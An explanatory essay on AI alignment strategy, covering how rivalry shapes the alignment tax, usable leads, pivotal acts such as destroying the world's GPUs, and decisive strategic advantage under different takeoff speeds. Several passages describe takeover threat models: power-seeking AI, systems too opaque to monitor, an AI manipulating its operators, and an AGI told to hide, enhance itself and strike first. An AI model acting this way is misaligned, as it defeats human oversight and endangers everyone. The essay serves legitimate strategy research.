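# How the distribution of AI capability determines how efficient alignment must be

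## Why the cost of alignment depends on who else is building AI

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A system is aligned if it does this reliably, including in situations nobody has tested. Researchers in the field worry mostly about future systems that can do scientific and engineering work better than people. A misaligned system with these abilities might gain control of money, computers or weapons, and people might be unable to correct it afterwards.

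To align an AI system, developers usually need extra time to test and inspect it. They may also have to give up the quickest way of building it, and the finished system may do some tasks less well. A developer with no rivals can put up with a good deal of this, since the main consequence is that it finishes later. Suppose, though, that five other companies are a few weeks behind and one of them does not intend to take the same precautions. If the careful developer spends six extra months on alignment, the careless company builds the dangerous system first, and the careful developer's precautions do not protect anyone from it.

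How efficient alignment must be depends partly on the capability distribution, meaning how many developers can build advanced AI and how much their capabilities differ.

The *alignment tax* is the time, money or capability that an aligned system loses compared with an unaligned one built with the same resources. An efficient alignment method has a low tax. Hospital equipment carries a similar tax because manufacturers have to do extra testing to make sure it does not kill patients. If hospitals bought on price alone and no regulator required the tests, a manufacturer that skipped them would undercut one that did not.

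A *lead* is the time a rival needs to reach the leading project's current capability. The rival that matters most is an *incautious rival*, a developer that would build or deploy a dangerous system without paying the alignment tax. It may be reckless, or it may sincerely doubt that there is any danger. The leader's *usable lead* is the time between when it first builds a dangerous-level system and when the first incautious rival does, minus a margin for error. A project with a careful competitor one month behind it can therefore still have a usable lead of a year.

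A *pivotal act* is an action, usually done with a powerful AI, that prevents others from later building a catastrophic one. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The length of takeoff affects how much a lead matters. If takeoff lasts a few months, a rival three months behind may have far weaker systems than the leader, but the difference would be very small if takeoff lasted ten years.

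### The alignment tax

The idea predates the name. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at UC Berkeley, used the term "benchmark" for whatever AI system works best and asked for an aligned counterpart to it. In *Scalable AI control*, the slides for a January 2017 talk, he required the counterpart to be nearly as efficient as the benchmark and to stay so as the underlying technology improved (Christiano, 2017). If researchers could not produce one, he wrote, developers would have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment.

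Christiano's 2019 talk "Current Work in AI Alignment" made the phrase "alignment tax" widely known. He gave it at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, and posted the slides as *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment on that post, the researcher Rohin Shah described the tax as the extra technical cost of safety and noted that Christiano applied it to alignment, not competence. A system that tries to do the right thing but does it badly has a competence problem. Some writers call the alignment tax a "safety tax."

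*Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes two extreme cases. In the first, there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. In the second, the tax is maximal and alignment removes everything useful, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. Reality presumably falls between these, and Christiano's talk separated two ways of dealing with the tax: developers can pay it, or researchers can reduce it. EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, a similar reference entry, counts coordination that helps whole groups pay, so paying need not depend on each company's goodwill.

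The losses take different forms, and they do not all matter in the same circumstances. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, distinguished three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model, a development tax is the effort and money spent on alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike also proposed measuring performance losses in a common unit, the extra computing power the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one. If the aligned model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match it, the tax is 100%.

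Leike's figures came from InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. He guessed that the alignment work had cost 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. The first round took about nine months, and by 2022 his team could do a fairly good job in three months. The performance tax was negative for most customers, because a model that follows instructions is easier to use than a raw one. On average, human evaluators preferred a small InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

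Such figures are encouraging about products, but they are weak evidence about a system that could do catastrophic damage. Leike expected the methods of 2022 to stop working on more capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on alignment, considered the more dangerous kind of system in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017). ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, means an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He argued that extra code, extra testing and the loss of the fastest options must make the aligned project slower. He imagined two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one that takes every shortcut and one that hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have more than a 25% chance of success. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

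He had no measurements and argued from comparisons with other engineering, including the hospital equipment above, rockets, and NASA software written almost without errors at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These comparisons make a substantial delay plausible but don't establish how long it would be. Some of his reasons, though, are specific to AI. If people must approve every major action a system takes, the project can move only as fast as those people can review its actions. If the developers don't trust a cloud provider with their code, they can't rent its computers. And a careful team will stop work after a strange result that a careless team would just patch.

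### One project far ahead, or many level rivals

If a project could build a dangerously capable system three years before anyone else, and aligning it adds two years, the project still finishes a year ahead. It hardly matters that its methods were slow or that the result is clumsy, provided the system can deal with the rivals. Unless something stops them, the first incautious rival will build its own system a year later, and the leader's two years of alignment work will only have postponed the danger. This is why discussions of a single leader so often turn to the much disputed idea of pivotal acts.

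Christiano described a version of this case in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, an essay for the online encyclopedia Arbital. In this version, a single, especially safety-conscious project keeps a large enough lead to use safe but inefficient AI. It must then hold that lead indefinitely, or until somebody finds AI that is both safe and efficient. A very fast takeoff would make the technical job easier still. If an efficient system could take over the world in one week, one that was ten times less efficient might need ten weeks, and the delay would matter only if competitors were right behind. Christiano thought such a takeoff unlikely, and he doubted that a takeover by an early project was feasible or desirable.

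Even the single leader cannot take as long as it likes. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*, written in July 2017 by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, lists discoveries that could use up a lead. It describes an imaginary company that understands how to build a general AI and could have it improving itself within a year if it did not care about the consequences. The team wants alarms that go off when the system reasons in some forbidden way, but finds that the system's internal workings are too opaque to monitor, or that the system was not designed for such monitors and large parts need rebuilding. Several of the repairs on the list take many months each. Soares concluded that a careful group would need more than a year of lead, and enough secrecy to avoid losing it to theft or leaks. He later called the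 list narrow and worried that readers would take it for a full account of the difficulty.

*Level rivals* are developers so close in capability that none of them has a usable lead. If one of them delays by two years, another will build the system first, and none is far enough ahead to stop the others. An aligned system therefore has to compete with unaligned ones in the market, and perhaps militarily. Each additional developer makes this harder, because safety depends on the least careful one. An alignment tax that nine companies out of ten would accept is still too high if the tenth can build the same system and won't accept it.

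A delay before deployment ends once the system is ready, so a long enough lead can cover it, but a performance tax continues for as long as the system operates. If unsafe systems earn more than safe ones, their owners can reinvest the difference, and the gap compounds. Christiano's Arbital essay roughly estimates that, in the present economy, a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply its owner's share of influence by somewhere between 30 and 1,000 in a decade. At that rate, a very small amount of unsafe investment would soon become a large part of the world, unless society reacts strongly.

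A mild commercial version of this may already have occurred. OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. The competing generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and spread more widely. Leike cautioned that the products differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not have been the reason. But he thought even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can easily switch suppliers.

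He made an exception for AI systems that a developer uses internally to do alignment research. These systems do not compete for customers, so their inefficiency matters less. Suppose the research would take computing worth 1% of the cost of developing the next model. An alignment tax of 1,000% would raise that to 11%, which a company might well accept. Delay is still a problem, because the research has to be finished before the more capable model arrives. A developer with evenly matched rivals can therefore still use expensive alignment methods on systems that don't have to compete, as long as the work is finished in time.

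### Between the two cases, and a way around them

In practice, a leader may have several months, which is enough for some alignment work but not all of it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* (2026) summarizes a draft strategy for a responsible leader whose competitors would overtake it within one to twelve months if it stopped. Under this strategy, the leader would spend most of that time on safety and keep the rest for what comes next. According to the summary, the most likely result is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI.

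In the same strategy, the size of the alignment tax determines what happens after the leader has solved alignment. If the tax is low, the leader can give the solution to its competitors, who will use it, and the world ends up with many aligned systems. If the tax is high, competitors who are racing hard will reject the solution. The leader then has to outrun them, get governments to restrain them, or sabotage them. A high tax can also weaken the leader's own position while it tries to do this.

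A third route, which includes government restraint, is to change the capability distribution or bind everyone in it. Rules could impose the alignment tax on all developers, so that careful ones are not put at a disadvantage. An agreement could keep incautious developers from building dangerous systems, or a government could lengthen the leader's head start. The time gained would vary widely with the political effort involved. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, pictured about ten years for safety work under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secured the lead, and two to nine months if a leading company had only its own head start.

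Christiano argued in *Desiderata for AI alignment* that the tax matters even with good rules, because a higher tax makes the rules harder to get and to keep. A country that holds back its own AI industry for safety's sake risks being overtaken by a less prudent one, and the temptation to be less prudent grows with the size of the sacrifice. In the Arbital essay he guessed that society had a good chance of coping if safe systems were 10% less efficient than unsafe ones, and was pretty unlikely to cope with a tenfold gap. If the gap is small, it might be enough for the most efficient jurisdictions to make unsafe projects slightly harder to run. These are one researcher's guesses about politics, but the direction seems right, and it means that technical progress and coordination can partly substitute for each other.

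### What a leader can afford and what it will choose

How long a leading AI company can spend on alignment without losing its lead depends mostly on how far ahead it is. A company with a usable lead of twelve months can spend six months on alignment work, but a company with a lead of three weeks cannot, however conscientious its managers are. Having enough time does not mean the company will use it for safety. That choice depends on what its managers believe and on what they stand to gain or lose.

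A company that could take the six months may still choose not to. Each month of delay loses it revenue from customers who would have paid for the unaligned model, and Leike observed that this happens even without a competitor. Its managers may also think the danger is exaggerated, or prefer to use the time to extend their lead. More generally, *Sociotechnical AI safety* (Krueger, 2023) describes safety from human extinction as a common good. Everyone alive benefits when one developer takes precautions, but that developer bears the cost, so it will tend to invest less in safety than would be best for everyone.

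Competition affects both developers' ability to work on safety and their incentive to do so, which is probably why people confuse the two. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. When one developer receives a big enough subsidy, the probability of disaster falls towards zero, because that developer can win the race and still have plenty of computing power left for safety. This result assumes that a disaster would harm the developer, which gives it a reason to use the surplus on safety. A smaller subsidy could make disaster more likely. Where safety significantly reduces performance, narrowing the gap between developers leads them to put less into safety.

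The AI2040 strategy describes the same gap between means and motive. The leaders of its imagined company are willing to slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but still lean towards carrying on in order to win. AI2040 expects real companies to be much less reasonable. It also considers a company that stops advancing, lets its rivals overtake it, and devotes itself entirely to safety research for the eventual winner to use. Such a company could accept almost any delay, since it would no longer be trying to finish first. AI2040 doubts that chief executives would allow this. Even if one did, the research would help only if the winner was willing to use it, and a winner that had raced hard would be unlikely to accept a method with a high alignment tax.

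## What a pivotal act is and what it costs

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. He made the definition strict because he expected researchers to stretch the term to cover their own work. A cure for cancer would save millions of lives, but it does not count because developers would go on building AI as before.

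Arbital illustrates pivotal events with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far more capable than any person. The dealer turns over cards until an ace appears, and a red ace is a good outcome while a black one is a catastrophe. An event that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not, because it would barely change the odds, though it would still be very welcome. Candidate pivotal acts include making some people much more intelligent than anyone alive today, running copies of human minds on computers, and preventing the creation of hostile superintelligences.

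The term "pivotal act" used to cover disasters as well, so an AI that took over the universe was also "pivotal". This was confusing because destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it, and a question about how hard pivotal acts are could refer to either. In November 2021 an editor changed the entry with Yudkowsky's agreement, and the term now covers only good acts. According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the term gained ground in 2020 and spread quickly after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute released a series of conversations in 2021. Most people seem to have learned it from context without reading the definition.

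Most discussions are about acts that stop rival projects, and people disagree about how long the stop must last. In one online exchange, somebody suggested dropping a nuclear weapon on every semiconductor factory. Someone replied that this would not be pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and face the same problem again. But if AI would otherwise kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give researchers 5 to 20 times as long to solve alignment, which might well change the outcome if they used the time.

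### Choosing the least dangerous plan

The plan that a developer chooses affects how well aligned its AI has to be. Arbital's *Minimality principle* is that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will keep the next ones from destroying the world six months later. "Least dangerous" refers to the thinking that the AI must do, so a plan with risky-looking actions may still be less dangerous than a quiet one. For example, an AI that could run a peaceful campaign to win over the world's governments would be very good at predicting and influencing people, and it could use that skill on its operators.

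The principle also applies to how the AI works internally. If it is dangerous for an AI to pursue a goal by searching every field of knowledge at once for useful strategies, its designers could confine routine work to one field at a time. The AI would need permission for a wider search, and its operators would check the result. This checking would add to the alignment tax.

### The argument that somebody must act

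Yudkowsky's best-known argument for needing a pivotal act is in his essay "AGI Ruin". Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who disagrees with much of it, quotes the central passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he did not think researchers were on course to achieve even this.

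Yudkowsky begins with a careful project that decides not to build a dangerous system. Other projects will build one anyway, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that within two years of the first developer becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. If all the large developers held back together, they would only delay the danger until weaker ones caught up.

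The main objection is that governments could enforce restraint on the latecomers too. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky guessed that at least some leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He worried about the next stage, when the technology had spread further. His first premise is therefore fairly safe for one company acting alone, but much more open to dispute for a group of governments that can control who gets the chips.

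His second premise is that a weak, safe AI will not stop the other projects either. He observed that a sponge is safe, but building one does not prevent a competitor from destroying the world six months later. He also argued that no clever use of a weak AI would stop the competitor. People cannot stop the other developers today, because those developers are about as capable as the people trying to stop them and do not want to be stopped. An AI that could succeed where people fail would have to do things that people cannot work out for themselves, so it could no longer be considered safe just because it is weak.

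A critic commenting on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* objected that this way of thinking leaves out small changes that add up. The critic's example was a programme with an 80% chance of getting 20% of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. If it worked and won over a fifth of the remaining developers each year, about a third would still be unpersuaded after five years. That would be a great improvement if the majority could then restrain the rest, but it would achieve little if, as Yudkowsky believes, any one of the rest could cause a catastrophe alone.

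Yudkowsky concludes from these two premises that somebody must align an AI well enough to perform one very large task. The AI must be able to kill everyone yet reliably not do so, and the first serious attempt has to work because there may be nobody left to make a second. Critics doubt that restricting the AI to one task makes alignment much easier. A commenter on Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) pointed out that the developer would need to defeat every country's armed forces and then either take over governing or persuade the governments that remained. An AI that could do all this safely might be about as hard to build as one people could trust with anything. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* suspected that the search for one decisive act replaces a messy problem with a tidier but harder one, and challenged readers to name any such act in the past three billion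 years.

The whole argument assumes that one incautious project is enough to cause a catastrophe. If other people could reliably defend themselves against whatever it built, nobody would need to stop it. Eli Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* states that the case for a pre-emptive act requires a form of conflict that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can prepare for cheaply or quietly. If defensive nanotechnology (molecular-scale machines) could reliably beat an attack with the same technology, that kind of attack would give no reason to strike first. Tyre still thinks the conditions are likely to hold, because an attacker will look for whichever method is hardest to defend against.

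The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) recommends many overlapping layers of defence, so that a failure in one need not be fatal. But it says defenders have a lasting disadvantage, because they must obey the law while attackers can ignore it, and because they may lose everything if an attacker wins in a single domain. The need for a pivotal act depends heavily on how strong the defence would be, which nobody has settled.

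### Destroying the world's AI chips

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run large AI systems. He does not advocate this, but he thinks every pivotal act he knows of is politically unmentionable, so he uses one that he can honestly disown when people object. He thinks it would require a slightly more powerful AI than would be needed to stop everyone else.

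In the imagined version, an AI designs microscopic machines that spread across the Earth, find large collections of chips and melt them. The machines would also have to remain in place and stop people from building replacements, since otherwise melting the chips would only cause a delay. In Yudkowsky's examples, the developer has between six months and three years to align the AI and get all this working.

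An AI that can invent such machines could also invent deadlier ones, so it has to be trustworthy while holding the power to kill everyone. It also could not practise the task, because one failed attempt to destroy the world's GPUs would reveal to everyone what the developer was trying to do. The machines would have to move safely among living things without harming people or damaging vital infrastructure. Yudkowsky thinks it would be so hard to align an AI for this task that he would never choose the task in practice.

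The developer would also have to decide what to destroy. Ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and chip designers could study the machines to learn which chip features they look for, then design AI chips without those features. The developer could respond by destroying more kinds of computer, which would make the ban more effective but do more damage to the economy, since supply chains and much else depend on those computers.

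Governments would probably treat the developer as an enemy, and the nearest one might arrest the staff and take the AI. A developer that could resist all of them would have what AI strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to impose its will on everyone else. Nobody would have voted for or agreed to this. Yudkowsky accepted that he could not imagine the owner or government of any leading AI company knowingly going along with a pivotal act. He found it somewhat easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. The reply was that larger countries would be strongly tempted to take the AI from a small state, especially one that had just helped destroy so much of other people's property.

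### Emulating human researchers

A less violent example in Arbital involves an AI that can build nanotechnology but cannot model human minds in any detail. Its operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and simulates them accurately at high speed. They use the device to copy about fifty researchers into computers, where the copies think 10,000 times faster than people outside.

Each of them would experience about 190 years during one week outside. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they could work slowly and check everything, while their rivals had only the week. If the speed-up were real, a developer could turn a very short usable lead into centuries of thinking. The gain would be smaller for research that depended on experiments on ordinary computers, because those would not run any faster.

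The slow part comes earlier, when the AI designs the scanner and its operators build and test it. This still requires very advanced engineering, but not an AI that understands its operators well enough to manipulate them. The AI must also develop the scanner without simulating whole human brains as test cases, so the first full test would be on a person. A faulty copy might seem normal but reason a little worse than the original, or care about slightly different things. After a few centuries of work, the effects could be serious and hard for anyone outside to detect.

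One advocate preferred emulation because it need not involve physically interfering with anyone else. That is a real advantage over destroying chips, but the developers would still have to persuade or stop a rival that was about to finish a dangerous system. The advocate hoped to avoid force if the developers had a long enough lead and worked fast enough, and if the AI that the emulated researchers eventually built could persuade the world to step back without deceiving or coercing anyone. The advocate admitted that these conditions are demanding. Outsiders would also have little reason to trust fifty people who had thought privately for centuries about how to handle everyone's future. A government that heard about the project might well attack before finding out what they had decided.

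### How rivals add to the cost

A leader with one rival might need to disable only a single group of data centres or reach an agreement with a single board of directors, but a leader with twenty has to deal with every rival that might act recklessly. If the leader had a 95% chance of stopping each rival, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 77% chance of stopping all five of five rivals and a 36% chance of stopping all twenty of twenty. The attempts would not be independent, though. One flaw in widely used software might expose every rival, but the first attack would also warn the others.

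Some projects would be hard to find. A developer that expects sabotage can also disconnect its computers from the internet, keep backups, and store spare parts where no software can reach them. Stuxnet, a computer worm probably made by two national governments, may have destroyed only about 10% of Iran's uranium centrifuges, even though its makers designed it for one kind of industrial equipment and knew exactly what hardware and software it would encounter. An advanced AI would presumably do better, but it would have to be almost completely successful against an unknown number of hidden projects.

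Emulation does not require the leader to reach any of these sites. More rivals make it harder mainly because one of them is more likely to be close behind, which leaves the leader less time to build the scanner. There would also be more rivals able to attack the project if they felt threatened.

Seth Herd (2024) argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that a slow takeoff would make a pivotal act particularly dangerous. The first AGI would not be able to invent machines that melt every GPU, so it would have to use more familiar methods, such as breaking into rival projects' software to sabotage them and then monitoring the world to prevent new ones. This could fail or provoke a nuclear war. A private company might not dare to try, and a government would be more willing but also more likely to start a war. Meanwhile, more groups would acquire AGIs that obeyed them.

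Herd compared the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to attack although all would be better off if nobody did. An owner could order an AGI to hide, make itself more capable and strike first, and ruthless owners would be more willing than decent ones to give that order. A commenter objected that if the first attacker usually wins, a pivotal act cannot be so hard, since it is itself a successful first attack. Herd agreed that the capabilities are the same, but replied that an act can succeed and still be very bloody, and that the worst person may be the one who carries it out. Both the objection and the reply seem right. A commenter on Herd's post also suggested that blocking other AGIs for the foreseeable future might be much easier than controlling the world for good.

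Steven Byrnes reached similar conclusions in a 2022 post on defending the world against out-of-control AGIs. As Herd summarizes it, Byrnes focused on all-out attacks by misaligned AGIs before society had strengthened its defences, especially attacks that set off a full nuclear exchange. Herd thought such attacks less likely, because he expected that AGIs would mostly follow instructions and that their first owners would avoid giving apocalyptic orders. Byrnes and Herd had different reasons for wanting to stop the spread of AGI, and better alignment would remove only the danger that Byrnes emphasized.

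Herd was more hopeful about a small number of AGI owners with similar values, who might carry out a pivotal act together. He compared this with nuclear weapons, which nine countries have and the world has so far survived. A handful of governments might agree to stop further development and use their AGIs to enforce the agreement. He did not expect even a small group to stay stable indefinitely without better ways of cooperating.

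### Acting alone or with others

Critch argued that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone attempts it. A company planning to shut down all the others by force would need staff willing to break into other people's property. Outsiders would not want to work with it, and as it grew, its employees would begin to suspect one another of disloyalty. If it gained the power to act, it would feel pressure to do so before anyone could interfere. Competitors would hear of the plan from former employees, fear for their safety, and take more risks to finish first. As a result, their usable lead and the leader's would both shrink.

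Critch accepted that humanity might need some way to shut down AI hardware in an emergency, but he did not think AI companies should plan it. He argued that, long before AGI, a company could show its surprising new capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate the technology. A commenter named John replied that the world had still not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous, despite plenty of frightening evidence about it. He thought a company that aimed to act alone was many times more likely to succeed than one that waited for governments, even allowing for the hostility it would cause, but he gave no calculation. Critch answered that John was ignoring what would lead up to the act, as if a company could prepare for it in secret and without consequences.

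In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many institutions could bring about the same change in stages. His example was a much more secure internet, with devices in many countries that could disable computers running rogue AIs with an electromagnetic pulse. One state might design the devices and others install them, so no single group would appear to be taking over the world. Yudkowsky complained that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would still have to monitor every computer and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another commenter worried that an AI might hack a system complicated enough to detect rogue AIs. Spreading the work among many institutions may make it more legitimate, but it does not remove the need for coercion.

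Rob B, commenting on the same post, feared that extra steps would slow the most careful projects, which would then either finish too late or cut corners on safety. He did not object to discussing Critch's approach, but he did not want people to treat pivotal acts as shameful, in case the world needed one. He gave distributed processes about a 2 to 5% chance of saving the future, and the critic who had defended small changes gave pivotal acts roughly the same chance. Another participant thought the company's original intentions would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would advise the company on whether acting alone was wise. That advice would be little help before the AGI exists, when competitors are deciding how fast to race.

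At least one advocate of pivotal acts, the person who had favoured emulating human researchers, has moved away from them. They later wrote that alignment looked too hard for humanity to rely on an aligned AI to save itself. They now preferred international agreements to ban dangerous technology, along with work on human enhancement, so that a later generation might handle the problem better. When somebody suggested keeping less consensual options in reserve in case the agreements failed, the former advocate asked how anyone would know they had failed before it was too late to try anything else.

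## How far ahead a project must be to act alone

A developer that wants to stop its rivals without their consent needs much better AI than they have, and needs it before they can respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard account of how large the gap must be in chapter 5 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination. A project with this advantage might choose not to use it, but if it suppressed its competitors, the result could be what Bostrom called a singleton, a single decision-maker for the whole world. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), her notes on the chapter for an online reading group, Katja Grace describes a singleton as strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, which would presumably include AI races.

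### Leads and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom compared the gap between a leader and its nearest follower with how long takeoff lasts. To estimate the gap, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons. The slower country lagged by about 49 months with the atomic bomb, 36 months with the hydrogen bomb, four months with satellites, one month with human spaceflight, four months with intercontinental missiles, and 60 months with missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads. Lags used to be far longer because knowledge spread much more slowly. China, for example, kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years.

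If takeoff lasted hours, days or weeks, the first project would almost certainly finish before another began. If it lasted many years or decades, several projects could go through it at the same time, and it might be that none ever got far enough ahead to overwhelm the others. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if takeoff was of intermediate length.

If a project has a six-month lead and takeoff lasts three months, it finishes three months before its rival starts, so the rival still has roughly human-level AI when the leader's is far beyond that. If takeoff lasts a year, the rival is six months into it when the leader finishes. If it lasts five years, the rival has only six months to go, and the two have been close together throughout. Even the 49 months that separated the first two atomic powers would be only about a fifth of a twenty-year takeoff. *The Polarity Problem* applies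 the same comparison to AI systems that seek power for themselves. If the first gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next, it will probably prevent the others from catching up.

A rival that is halfway through takeoff in time may have made much less than half of the gain in capability. Bostrom described the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving an AI divided by how hard it is to improve further. When the AI itself supplies much of the effort, each improvement speeds up the next. In one of his illustrations, capability doubles every 18 months until the AI contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within just under 18 months of that point.

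Suppose a rival follows the same curve six months later. At the start of those 18 months, the leader is about 26% more capable than the rival. When the leader has its thousandfold gain, the rival has reached only about four times the leader's starting level, so the leader is about 260 times more capable. The curve shows how a project could pull far ahead of a rival whose own takeoff had already begun, but not how much capability it takes to win a war. Bostrom offered it only as an illustration, and it would fail as the AI approached physical limits.

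### Could one project pull ahead in a gradual takeoff?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slow takeoff could still produce a single winner, although many people have concluded otherwise. He started from Christiano's expectation that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that at several points in the past 300 years, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of defeating the whole world of 1910. A 30-year lead in that period should be equivalent to a lead of three years if progress is 10 times faster, or about four months if it is 100 times faster.

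*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, cites the Gulf War as a more recent case in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years was decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so its defeat is weak evidence of how a nuclear-armed rival would fare.

Kokotajlo argued that a project could get ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. His critics had objected that no project could innovate that fast. In his simple model, each project publishes its discoveries or keeps them secret, and can use its own secrets plus everything others publish. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even though the others together discover more. He expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because people and institutions would not change much. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan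 Project and still took four years longer to build a bomb. He also thought investors or a parent company could support a secretive project for about five years, as Google's parent company was then supporting DeepMind through heavy losses.

He put the chance that some project would gain a decisive advantage in this way at 30% or more. In his scenario, the leader starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution, which requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times. But the range he started from went as low as a tenfold speed-up, at which six months would equal only five years.

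A few months later Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in secret discoveries with a lead measured in time. If a project has 30 discoveries that its rival lacks, and the rival makes ten a year, the project is three years ahead. If the rival speeds up to 100 a year, the same 30 discoveries give a lead of less than four months. A leader that made all its own discoveries would speed up too, and its lead in time would stay the same. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would get most of the same benefit, and its lead would shrink greatly. Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough, but he now thought it would be very hard to keep one that long throughout a gradual takeoff, except for a company that did perhaps 30% of the world's strategically important research at the start.

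Christiano had given a broader reason for doubt in Grace's reading group. New technologies usually spread, because their owners earn more by selling them widely than by keeping them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, and he thought this unlikely. (A project spending $100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to produce as much.) A commenter objected that the team could concentrate on defeating the world's armed forces, or steal wealth that others had created. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that a government was more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to lose its own to the company.

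The economist Robin Hanson likewise expects AI to improve through many small advances by many firms, which trade with one another and copy what works. *How far can AI jump* contrasts this sharing with the relations between species, which share almost none of the relevant information. Humans seem to have overtaken other species for this reason, but people share so much with one another that no human group has stayed permanently ahead. An AI project would have to be unusually good at keeping its discoveries to itself to do so.

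Secrecy would also cost the project money. Christiano argued that a company that refused to sell its technology would have less money for further research than competitors that sold theirs. In a very fast-growing economy, the investors who could afford to support it one year might be comparatively poor a few years later. But the company could sell access to its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo also suggested that a government could tax the whole economy to fund a secret project. Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress were faster, but he doubted that a company could do it alone.

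In the reference table *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, Christiano and Kokotajlo both expect AI to change the world a great deal before it reaches a critical level of capability, and neither expects one project to have a sudden breakthrough. They disagree about whether a single project could still get massively ahead.

### When AI does the research

Automated AI research might make it easier to get ahead. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organization Forethought, concludes that once AI systems could do all the work of AI research, better software could plausibly make progress faster and faster, even with no added hardware. A leader could then improve its AI a great deal without waiting for new chip factories or releasing anything its rivals could copy.

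Faster progress would make each month of lead worth more. If AI capability doubles every six months, a rival six months behind is half as capable as the leader. If it doubles every month, the same lag leaves the rival one sixty-fourth as capable.

But the rival might not stay six months behind. If the leader sold access to its best research system, the rival could use it to speed up too, and the lead would shrink in the way Kokotajlo described. The leader would protect its lead better by keeping the system for its own use. A company with more chips can also run more automated researchers, so a well-equipped follower might overtake the leader. Even if software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware, the gaps between developers might not widen.

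Even a very large lead in software might take time to turn into power over others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that there will probably be a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if developers keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. This tenfold speed-up is at the lower end of Kokotajlo's range. The paper also cites sceptics, who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. A project could avoid much of this delay if it planned to break into its rivals' computers, but not if it needed new weapons.

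### Theft, publication and staff

A company can lose its lead if somebody steals its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it. A thief with enough chips who was a year behind could roughly catch up in the time it took to copy the files.

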